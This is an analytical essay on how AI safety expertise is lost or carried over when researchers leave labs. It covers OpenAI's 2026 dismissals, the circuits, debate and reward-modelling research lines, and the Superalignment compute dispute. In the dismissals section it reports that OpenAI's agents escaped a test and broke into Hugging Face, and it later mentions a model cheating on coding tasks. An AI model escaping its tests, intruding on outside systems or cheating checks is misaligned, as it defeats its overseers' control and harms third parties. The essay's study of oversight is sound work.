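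In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011), Guy David and Tanguy Brachet separated the experience that ambulance companies lose when people leave from the experience they lose when those who stay get out of practice. Turnover had about twice as large an effect as lack of practice. Ambulance companies are probably a better guide to research than the shipyards are, since much of the skill belongs to the individual, but paramedics repeat similar tasks far more often than researchers do.

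At a frontier lab, ordinary turnover alone would not produce losses as fast as Thompson's or Benkard's. If researchers leave at a rate of 0.20 a year, as estimated for OpenAI, and each takes an equal share of the knowledge without passing any on, the lab would still have e^(−0.20), or 82%, of its knowledge after a year. With a λ of 0.95 it would have 54%, so departures would explain about a third of the loss, and the rest would have to come from people forgetting or changing jobs within the company.

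But this average spreads the loss evenly, which is unrealistic for a small team. The team may lose almost nothing when one of three people who understand the training code leaves, but if only one person understands it, the team loses that knowledge the day that person leaves.

### Relearning how to make nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons programmes resemble safety research in some ways, since few people do the work, it takes years, and much of it is secret. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that designing a bomb depends on judgement people acquire by doing it, including when to trust a computer simulation. If one generation stopped designing and testing bombs without training the next, its successors would have to reinvent part of the skill.

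Their historical evidence is that later programmes did not move quickly even with help from earlier ones. The Manhattan Project took about three years. British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, but Britain still needed more than five years to get from its decision to build one in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952. The Soviet Union took four years after the war, although the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on details of the American design. These comparisons are at most suggestive, because the countries had different resources and spent much of the time producing plutonium. The interviews record what designers believed about their own skill, and designers had an interest in being hard to replace.

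The American effort to remake a material called Fogbank is more direct evidence. Fogbank is used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and its production had ended by the early 1990s. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it needed more Fogbank. According to a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the makers had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Trouble remaking Fogbank delayed the refurbished warhead by about a year and added $69 million to the cost.

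A 2009 article from Los Alamos, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, traces the problem to an impurity in one of the original ingredients. The modern process removed the impurity, and the new material did not come out right. Engineers eventually discovered that the impurity was essential, which the original workers had never known.

Keeping the old staff might not have been enough, because none of them could have told a successor about the impurity. They might still have found the fault sooner, since they knew what good material looked like and would have known that the cleaning step was new. The case also shows that lost knowledge can sometimes be recovered with effort, as the engineers eventually recovered the process. For an AI safety team, the equivalent would be a test that works only because of some unnoticed feature of the old training data. A successor who replaced the data with a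 cleaner version could break the test without knowing it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. That July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent inquiry. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR and that Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation.

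OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduced, it referred to "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described, but did not say what the breach was. The company denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni says investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to help read the agents' logs. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

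All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni also thinks the company put its near-term interests ahead of safety, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

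Whichever account is right, the same knowledge is at stake. METR published its findings in August, and OpenAI presumably still has the logs. Korbak would also have known what METR had asked to see, which requests OpenAI had refused, and what the two sides had settled informally. Some of this should be on Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. But he and Greenblatt also used Signal, a private messaging app. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI cited their disappearing messages as a reason for firing them. Anything they discussed only on Signal may now exist only in their memories.

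METR has since hired Greenblatt, so it may now know more about some of these exchanges than OpenAI does. This is the kind of outside archive Walsh and Ungson described, though OpenAI can't consult it as freely as it could an employee.

Balesni worked on an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He had written a proposal with colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. A successor can read the proposal, but would have to find out again which objections people raised in private and who might change their mind. The science behind the proposal is less likely to be lost. Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI after their 2025 paper, so they had learned elsewhere much of what they knew about monitoring, and their co-authors at other labs know it too.

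No public account of the dismissals names an experiment that OpenAI can no longer repeat or a question from METR that it can no longer answer. People who follow the field quickly described the dismissals as a severe loss, and thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes one who called the three central to OpenAI's biggest safety developments of recent months. That may be correct, but it doesn't show that nobody else could continue their work.

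The relationship with METR has also survived, at least formally. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end it, but on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR had proposed.

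The argument over METR's access began before the dismissals, so Korbak's absence doesn't necessarily explain the narrower scope. During the summer, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR was getting too little access. Balesni says that auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in the week he left. Losing an ally inside the company may have weakened METR's position. But that would be a loss of influence rather than knowledge, and OpenAI could have imposed the same limits even if all its staff had stayed.

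The dismissals may have affected what the remaining staff are willing to tell evaluators. Korbak says he has heard from colleagues who are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. If he is right, the company could lose the use of knowledge that its employees still have. OpenAI replies that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety groups. The new agreements already restrict such conversations. Apollo, one of the four organisations, must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

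METR could check for lost knowledge by noting which questions OpenAI used to answer within a day and now can't answer. OpenAI could run a stricter test by giving the Hugging Face logs and written records to someone who took no part in the investigation. If that person could reproduce the main findings and explain the choices behind them, the records would have preserved most of what mattered.

### David Robinson's exit

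Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. He had joined in 2023 as head of policy planning, according to Mint, and from October 2024 he worked on safety transparency, according to Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026). The Israeli newspaper Globes (2026) reports that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI assesses and manages severe risks from its models.

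In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that OpenAI's culture relied on fixing problems as they appeared, which he considered too dangerous for more capable systems. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed to fight for change, but found this next to impossible at the company's pace. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports OpenAI's response that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is expanding its work with outside evaluators.

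Robinson's work was unusually well documented because his job was to produce documents. His successor can read all 12 reports and the framework, but won't learn from them which claims he removed because the evidence was too weak, or which team usually sent its results too late to be checked. Robinson would also have known why the framework sets a threshold where it does. Drafts and comments may preserve some of this, if OpenAI kept them and the successor has time to read them. If all 12 launches fell within his two years in the transparency job, they came every two months on average, and a successor working at that pace would have little time for old drafts.

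Other departures could make the loss worse. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, the larger group Robinson belonged to, had also left in 2026. If both men knew why OpenAI had made a particular decision, the company still had that knowledge after the first left but may have lost it when the second did. But other people worked on the reports and the framework, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much they remember. The next revision of the framework will be only a partial test, because if the new authors change a threshold without mentioning the reason for the old one, they may not know the reason or may have decided not to publish it.

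### When forgetting helps

AI changes quickly, so some of what a departing researcher knows would soon have been useless anyway. If half of a researcher's knowledge goes out of date every year, everything they know today is worth about 1.4 years of full use to the team. If half goes out of date every five years, it is worth about seven years, so the team loses five times as much when the researcher leaves. These rates are only illustrations, as nobody seems to have measured how quickly safety researchers' knowledge goes out of date.

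Chain-of-thought monitoring could suddenly become outdated. This summer, some AI company workers discussed models that would reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. If labs adopted such designs, much of the practical skill of reading a model's written reasoning would lose its value, even at a lab that had kept all its experts.

Experience can also hold a team back. A method that failed on a small model in 2023 may work on a much larger one today, but the people who remember the failure may refuse to try it again. James March simulated a general version of this problem in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Members of an organisation learn its shared beliefs, and the organisation updates those beliefs by learning from the members who know better. Eventually everyone believes the same things and learning stops, even if the world has changed. Moderate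 turnover helps in the simulation because newcomers, though they know less on average, bring in beliefs that the others have lost. When turnover is too high, people leave before the organisation can learn from them.

A lab can't use a simulation to work out how much turnover is moderate. The simulation also assumes that people leave at random, and the benefit would be smaller if those who disagreed with the shared beliefs left first. Robinson and Korbak weren't defending old approaches that OpenAI needed to forget. Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear energy, and Korbak had pressed OpenAI to give METR more access.

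## When a research line moves with its people

When a safety researcher joins another lab, the old employer loses some of their knowledge and the new one gains it, so the field may lose very little. It may even benefit. A better way to supervise AI models does little good at a company where nobody knows how to apply it, and after the move two labs can use a method that only one understood before.

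This argument depends on three assumptions. Most of the researcher's knowledge has to stay useful after a change of employer. The new employer has to let the researcher continue with the same problem. And the old employer has to keep enough knowledge to go on using the method; otherwise the field still has only one lab that understands it.

Suppose the researcher can do 80% as much at the new lab as the whole team did at the old one, and the colleagues left behind can do 40% as much. Together the two labs have 120% of the original capacity, so the method will probably be applied to more models. But neither lab is as strong as the old team, so the hardest problems may take longer. If the new employer assigns the researcher to something else, only the colleagues' 40% is left. These numbers are invented, but they show why all three assumptions matter.

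### Three research lines and six moves

Chris Olah has taken his work on circuits to a new employer twice. At Google Brain he co-wrote *Feature Visualization* (2017) and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which showed what the individual parts of an image-recognition network respond to. He moved to OpenAI in 2018, and the next main paper, *Activation Atlas* (2019), had authors at both companies. In March 2020, he and five OpenAI colleagues opened the Circuits series with *Zoom In*. They traced, for example, how a network combines detectors for wheels and windows into a detector for cars. They also reported that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which was an obstacle to this work.

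Olah left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. The last articles in the Circuits series came out in April 2021, and Anthropic's first paper on the subject, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, followed in December. Olah was the only one of the six *Zoom In* authors who worked on it, and the team now studied language models instead of image recognition models. Neurons that respond to several features were still an obstacle. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explained why a network might pack features together this way, and later papers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to separate them. In March 2025 Anthropic traced circuits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models.

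OpenAI seems to have published little comparable work for two years after the Circuits series ended. In May 2023 it released *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, co-written by Nick Cammarata, who had also co-written *Zoom In*. A large study of sparse autoencoders followed in June 2024, and in November 2025 OpenAI researchers trained small models with most of their connections removed, which made the circuits easier to find. So OpenAI kept some of the expertise but took a long time to produce much with it.

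Google regained expertise by hiring Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah on Anthropic's 2021 paper and went on to lead an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His team deprioritized sparse autoencoders in 2025 after disappointing results on practical tasks. *Position* (2026) describes a wider shift at DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to more pragmatic methods, and treats Anthropic as the exception among the largest labs. OpenAI's 2025 paper suggests that Anthropic is not entirely alone, but ambitious reverse-engineering probably depends more on one employer than it did two years ago.

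Debate is a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people who check them. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person judges which has the better case. Its proponents hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). In February 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell suggested testing it with human debaters, since the language models of the time could not argue well enough.

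Irving moved to DeepMind later that year, and his next main paper on debate did not appear until November 2023. In between, he worked on language models, including Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained to follow a set of rules. The delay may have had little to do with the move, because nobody could test debate properly without better language models.

Beth Barnes and Christiano continued the work on debate at OpenAI. By December 2020 they had described a serious weakness in the method. A dishonest debater can split a false argument into so many plausible steps that an honest opponent can't find the mistake. Christiano left OpenAI early in 2021, and the company does not seem to have published another major study of debate in its original form.

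At DeepMind, Irving and two colleagues worked on a different weakness of the 2018 version, its assumption that the debaters had unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), they designed a version in which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more.

Irving left in 2024 for what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies how to make them safe. DeepMind researchers continued the work and in July 2024 published experiments in which weaker language models judged debates between stronger ones. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer.

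In June 2025 Irving and the same two co-authors, who were still at DeepMind, published a new kind of debate designed to overcome the weakness that Barnes and Christiano had found. It is at best a partial solution, because its guarantee depends on further technical assumptions, but people at a rival company and a government institute had made progress on a problem first described at OpenAI four and a half years earlier. Like other scalable oversight methods, debate is still some way from practical use.

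The last of the three lines, reward modelling, began at OpenAI and DeepMind at the same time. People compare pairs of outputs, a separate model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the main system to produce outputs that this model rates highly. Researchers at the two companies, including Jan Leike, published the method together in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. In 2018 Leike and his colleagues at DeepMind proposed extending the method to tasks that people cannot judge alone, with AI assistants trained in the same way helping them judge.

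Leike joined OpenAI in January 2021. That September he and his new colleagues published a system that summarised books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries, so people could check a step without reading the whole book. He later worked on using reward models to make language models follow instructions, and on models that help people find mistakes in an answer.

In May 2024 Leike left for Anthropic, and OpenAI closed the Superalignment team he had co-led. Over the next two months, OpenAI published three more papers he had co-written. In June 2025, he and others at Anthropic trained models on labels the models had produced themselves, for cases where human labels are unreliable (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*). Collin Burns, a co-author, had led a study of a closely related problem at OpenAI in 2023, so at least two people had brought this work from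 OpenAI to Anthropic. Leike was still leading alignment research at Anthropic in January 2026.

Both of Leike's former employers continued related work. DeepMind used reward models to train Sparrow, and its 2025 research agenda emphasizes amplified oversight, its term for much the same problem as scalable oversight. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers had a weaker model read a stronger model's chain of thought to catch it cheating on coding tasks. This work differs from Leike's but addresses the same question of how a weaker supervisor can check a stronger system.

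| Move | Last main paper from the old employer | First main paper from the new one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah, Google Brain to OpenAI | March 2018 | March 2019 | 12 months |
| Olah, OpenAI to Anthropic | April 2021 | December 2021 | 8 months |
| Irving, OpenAI to DeepMind | February 2019 | November 2023 | 57 months |
| Irving, DeepMind to UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | May 2025 | 18 months |
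| Leike, DeepMind to OpenAI | June 2020 | September 2021 | 15 months |
| Leike, OpenAI to Anthropic | July 2024 | June 2025 | 11 months |

The table counts only main papers on the same research line, so smaller pieces of work may have appeared during the gaps. Most of the gaps are also unremarkable, since a full year passed between *Activation Atlas* and *Zoom In* even though Olah did not change employer. Only Irving's move to DeepMind was followed by a gap much longer than research of this kind often takes.

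These three research lines are easy to trace because they survived a move. A line that ended when its leader changed jobs would have left no later papers to find, so we can't conclude from these cases that research lines usually survive. All three men were also senior enough to have some say in what they worked on. In another case, Lilian Weng did not resume her safety work when she rejoined OpenAI.

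Other research lines give a gloomier picture. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and interpretability fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. Because the field expanded, a topic's share can fall even as its number of papers grows. Some of the yearly figures are also based on fewer than 50 papers, and they don't show how much of the decline was related to people changing jobs.

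### Whether performance moves with the person

The best-known evidence against portability comes from *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), which followed 1,052 stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. An analyst counted as a star if *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked them among the best in their industry, based on votes by the professional investors who used their research. Analysts make a good test because most of those who changed jobs stayed in New York, covered the same industry and served the same clients.

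Of the stars who changed banks, 46% did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. The size of the drop depended on where they went:

| Type of move | Share of moves | What happened to performance |
|---|---|---|
| Between banks with similar resources | 57% | Fell for two years, then matched that of analysts who had stayed put |
| From one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one | About 25% | Fell the most |
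| From a smaller bank to one of the six biggest | 18% | Often did not fall, but did not improve either |

Stars who brought colleagues with them also did better than those who moved alone. *Can They Take It With Them?*, a later paper on star analysts, found no significant decline in performance among those who moved with teammates.

These results may exaggerate how much skill the analysts lost. Investors' votes probably reflect a bank's reputation and sales staff as well as the quality of the research. Some analysts may also have moved at the peak of their careers, when their rankings were likely to fall anyway. And people who can persuade a whole team to follow them may already be better than average, so it's hard to tell how much the team helped.

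Professors lose much less when they move. Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, studied 11,535 American academics who changed universities between 2011 and 2020. They compared each person's output and citations after the move with a projection of that person's earlier trend. Output stayed within about 5% of the projection, even for people who moved to a more prestigious university. Citations fell to about 11% below the projection after four years, but a separate comparison with similar colleagues who had stayed found almost no effect on either measure.

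Professors usually choose their own problems and can take their grants and contacts with them when they move. A safety researcher at a frontier lab is more like an analyst, because the work depends on the employer's models, software and engineers. A move between frontier labs would then resemble an analyst's move between banks of similar size, with perhaps two slower years while the researcher learns a new system. A move to a university or a small non-profit would disrupt the work more if it needs unreleased models, and perhaps not at all if it is mathematical, as Irving's work on debate mostly is.

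Two slower years matter more if the person soon moves again. Groysberg and colleagues found that 36% of the hired stars left their new bank within three years and another 29% within the next two, a departure rate of about 0.21 a year. This is almost the same as the estimate for OpenAI. If the early departures were spread evenly, about a quarter of the stars left before the end of a two-year slump.

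The analysts kept covering the same industries because the banks had hired them to do so. The study therefore can't show how often a new employer moves people to other work. Reassignment is a more likely explanation for a gap like Irving's than a loss of skill.

### What the colleagues left behind lose

The effect of a resignation on the people who remain is hard to measure. Researchers often leave because a project is going badly or the company has lost interest in it, and such a project would have declined even if they had stayed. Several economists have instead studied scientists' sudden deaths, which are unrelated to how well the research was going.

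They compare the colleagues of the person who died with similar people whose colleagues lived:

effect = (change in the bereaved group) − (change in the comparison group).

If the bereaved group's output falls from 10 papers a year to 9.5 while the comparison group's rises from 10 to 10.3, the estimated effect is a drop of 0.8 papers a year, or about 8%. The comparison group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as those from ageing or research funding.

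*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) used this method to study 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly and their co-authors, a total of 5,267 pairs. The co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The fall became clear only after three or four years, perhaps because the dead scientist's last ideas and grants kept people busy until then. Output fell by 12.2% among co-authors whose topics were most similar to the dead scientist's.

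Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. Missing skills or connections do not seem to explain most of the losses, since the closest collaborators did not suffer significantly more than occasional ones, and co-authors whose star had links to the funding agency did no worse than others. If the same is true of safety teams, replacing a departed leader's technical skills might not restore the team's output. Someone who studies the delay for only a year after a leader leaves may also miss most of the damage.

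Ordinary inventors also suffer when they lose a partner. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used American tax and patent records to follow the co-inventors of 4,714 people who died at 60 or younger. After eight years, the survivors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations from later patents, were down 15%. Most of the lost patents were ones the pair would have produced together.

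The effect was largest for people who had worked together closely. Jaravel and colleagues ruled out disruption to the whole company as the cause by looking at inventors there who had never worked with the deceased. They attribute the loss to "team-specific capital", the skills and knowledge that are useful only within a particular partnership. Partners build it up over several projects, so even a good replacement would need years to reach the same point.

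A team that moves together can keep this capital. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that American inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt, but those who relocated together became more productive. Bankruptcy is a useful comparison because everyone has to consider leaving, although the inventors who found jobs together may have been the most promising. A group departure may therefore be the best case for the research line, even though it is the worst for the old employer.

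The Circuits work is a partial exception, since it prospered at Anthropic even though five of the six *Zoom In* authors did not move there at first. Olah may have been unusually important to the work, or Anthropic's money and staff may have made up for the lost partnerships.

Studies of researchers' deaths probably overstate how much the field loses when someone changes jobs. A researcher who moves takes ideas to a new employer, where new colleagues learn from them, and may keep working with old colleagues. Olah's name was on OpenAI papers published after he left, and Irving still writes with people at DeepMind.

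Evidence from researchers' deaths could understate the harm to an employer when a researcher leaves. Someone who leaves for a rival can recruit former teammates, and the rival may use the work to compete. Colleagues may also be less willing to finish the project of someone who resigned in protest than that of someone who died.

Losing a leading researcher can also make it easier for others to enter a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to the fields of stars who died early. Former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in those fields, while newcomers published 8.6% more, according to Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds*. The newcomers drew on different earlier research. This is less likely to happen across the field when a safety researcher moves to another organization,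 because the same person still dominates it. It could happen inside the old lab, where colleagues may feel freer to try something else.

The old employer may also learn from its researcher's new one. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* (Corredoira and Rosenkopf, 2010) examined about 42,000 patents from 154 semiconductor firms. After a firm lost an inventor to another company, it became more likely to cite that company's patents. Former colleagues may have stayed in touch, or the firm may have started following the other company's work.

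The effect was strong between distant firms and weak between neighbours, who already had other ways to hear about each other's work. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, so one more departure probably adds little to what either knows about the other. Patents are also public, while much of a frontier lab's knowledge is confidential. The dispute over what OpenAI's dismissed researchers told outsiders shows how risky it can be to discuss work with a friend at another organisation.

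### What the new employer learns

A company does not always learn what its new hires know. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) followed the patents of engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones, to see when the new employer built on the old employer's inventions. This was more likely when the new employer was less tied to its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core business. An earlier study, *Mobility of engineers and cross-border knowledge building* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2001), suggested that engineers who made such moves had significantly helped Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers catch up.

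Anthropic in 2021 fits the first condition about as well as any company could, because it had no past technology. DeepMind in 2019 already had a large research programme, and Irving's research on debate took much longer to reappear there. Two cases can't confirm the pattern, especially since debate research needed better models first. The last condition suggests that safety research could spread well even to a company whose main business is something else, provided the company lets its safety researchers work without interference.

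*Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) measured how far the knowledge then spreads within the company. After a firm hired an inventor, its use of that person's earlier inventions rose by about 219%. The recruit accounted for almost half of the increase, but the colleagues' share was still somewhat more than 100% of the firm's original use, so they did learn something.

An earlier version of *Recruiting for Ideas* found that recruits' own share of the hiring firm's use of their earlier inventions stayed surprisingly high over time. A lab that hires the leader of a research line may therefore keep the line only as long as the leader stays. If the leader leaves after two years, the lab could lose close to half of what it gained. This weakens the case that moves help the field, because the second lab may never learn the method well enough to continue without the leader.

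### Whether safety expertise is gathering at a few labs

Even if every research line survived, moves could leave too many safety researchers in one place. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, argue that researchers' moves have concentrated safety work outside the largest lab, with limited direct effect on OpenAI's own models. Two of the three lines described above ended up at Anthropic. OpenAI once employed the leaders of all three but no longer employs any of them. OpenAI and Google continue to build models that compete with Anthropic's.

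Some people have moved in the opposite direction. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to lead preparedness at OpenAI, which also hired Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni from outside and later dismissed them. Nobody can say how concentrated safety staff have become without a count of them at each lab.

How much the move matters depends on how well methods spread. Suppose two labs each have an 8% chance of a serious accident every year if they employ no safety researchers, and every ten researchers halve that chance. There are 20 researchers in all. The table gives the expected total number of accidents at the two labs over 100 years.

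| How much a lab benefits from the other lab's researchers | Ten at each lab | All 20 at one lab |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 10 |
| Half as much as from its own | 5.7 | 6 |
| As much as from its own | 4 | 4 |

If methods don't spread, concentration raises the number of accidents by a quarter, because the last few researchers at a well-staffed lab prevent less harm than the first few at an empty one. If methods spread even halfway, the difference almost disappears. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out that 20 people working together may accomplish more than two groups of ten.

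Published methods have often spread quickly. In March 2022, OpenAI described how it had used reward modelling to make its language models follow instructions. Anthropic published a similar study in April and DeepMind in September. Sparse autoencoders took a little longer to spread. Anthropic published its first major results from using them on language models in October 2023, DeepMind published an improved version in April 2024, and OpenAI published its own study in June.

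In both cases, the lab had already hired people with relevant experience. Several of those who worked on Anthropic's 2022 paper had worked on language models at OpenAI, and Nanda had learned about circuits at Anthropic before he joined DeepMind. Papers and moves probably work together, since a lab can make better use of a paper if it employs someone who knows the subject. AI researchers can also share working code, which gives them an advantage over the physicists who struggled to copy a laser from written instructions. Anthropic, for example, released its circuit-tracing tools in 2025.

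Reward modelling may be a poor guide to how other safety methods will spread. It made chatbots more useful to customers, so every company had a commercial reason to adopt it. A method that only reveals whether a model is deceiving its developers has less commercial appeal, and a company under pressure to release its next model might not adopt it even after reading the paper that describes it.

Labs can also exchange methods directly. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) presents this collaboration as a model for further work between labs. It also proposes that labs share safety techniques and incident reports, so that they don't all have to solve the same problems or repeat the same mistakes. No one has to change jobs for this kind of exchange, but it covers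 only what the companies agree to share.

Lawsuits may make it harder for knowledge to spread through hiring. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, over claims that it used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. A lab worried about a similar lawsuit might tell a new safety researcher to avoid anything close to their old project. The researcher would still bring general skills and judgement, but the lab would have to restart the research line from public information.

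Papers also can't replace a senior person's influence. When Leike left OpenAI, his colleagues could still read everything he had published, but the company had lost someone with the standing to ask its leaders for computing power or to argue against a release. A lab could hire an equally good researcher, but the new person wouldn't have the same influence without the same authority.

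## When a research line is abandoned

A research line is abandoned when work on it ends everywhere, not only at one employer. Dissolving a team means closing it as a unit, whether or not its members leave or its work stops. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the company dissolved the team he had co-led, but other people carried on most of its research. It is therefore only partly true that the project ended because its leaders left, as people often describe it.

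### Four reasons why work stops

Most abandoned research lines show the same outward signs: the leaders leave, the company stops mentioning the team, and fewer papers appear. The cause matters because longer tenures can save a project only if it is failing for lack of people. If managers have already taken away a team's computing power, persuading its members to stay another two years will achieve little.

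| Why the work stopped | What happened first | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People left and nobody could continue | Resignations or dismissals, while the project still had its budget | The people who left may continue it, if their new employer lets them |
| Managers withdrew resources and people left as a result | Refused requests, or transfers of staff to other work | Organisations willing to pay for the work continue it |
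| The evidence turned against the approach | Disappointing results | Other groups that know the results also cut back |
| The work was finished or absorbed | A result that met the original aim, or a handover to another team | Others use the result without repeating the research |

The order of events is the most useful test of whether a researcher's departure led to a project being cut, but it can mislead. Researchers who expect a cut may resign before it comes, so the cut looks like a consequence of their departure. Managers may refuse to fund a project because they know its leader is about to leave. A researcher may also stop working on a project months before formally resigning.

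Checking whether anyone continued the work elsewhere also helps. A rival lab has little reason to take up a method it knows doesn't work, but it may not know if the first lab kept its failures private.

### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced the team on 5 July 2023. The team aimed to solve within four years the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI systems much smarter than people). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Leike. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

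People would first have to be able to trust that system, so the plan had five strands of research:

- Scalable oversight: using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems.
- Generalisation: understanding how a model that people have supervised on some tasks behaves on tasks they cannot supervise.
- Robustness: searching automatically for problematic behaviour.
- Automated interpretability: searching automatically for problems inside the model.
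- Adversarial testing: deliberately training misaligned models to check whether the other methods detect them.

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate this. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units a year or 20 units over all four years. The team could have received that four-year total evenly, at five units a year, or received one or two units a year for three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the fourth.

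A small share in the first year therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. According to a 2026 New Yorker investigation cited by Tech Brew, the team received only about 1% to 2% of the computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. Most people would have expected far more from the announcement, but that share would fit a plan that left most of the computing power for the last year.

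The refused requests are stronger evidence. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. About six people familiar with the team said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests, even though the team's total use never came close to 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. If OpenAI had planned to provide most of the computing power later, it could have said so, but Kahn found no sign that it did.

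This account comes mainly from anonymous sources who sympathised with the team or knew its work well, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

### Whether the shortage came before the departures

The shortage came before Leike's resignation. He wrote that the work had been getting harder "over the past few months" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time before reaching a breaking point (Fortune, 2024). The team had already lost William Saunders, who left earlier in 2024, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*).

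Press accounts of the team's final week differ slightly on when Leike resigned. Kahn gives the date as Friday 17 May, but Hetzner quoted Leike's announcement, "I resigned", in an article published on Wednesday 15 May. Friday was probably the day Leike explained his reasons. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

Sutskever's departure is harder to date. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman, and he never came back to work after Altman's return. He formally left in May 2024, months after the shortage began. But the team had in practice lost him six months earlier, and five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that.

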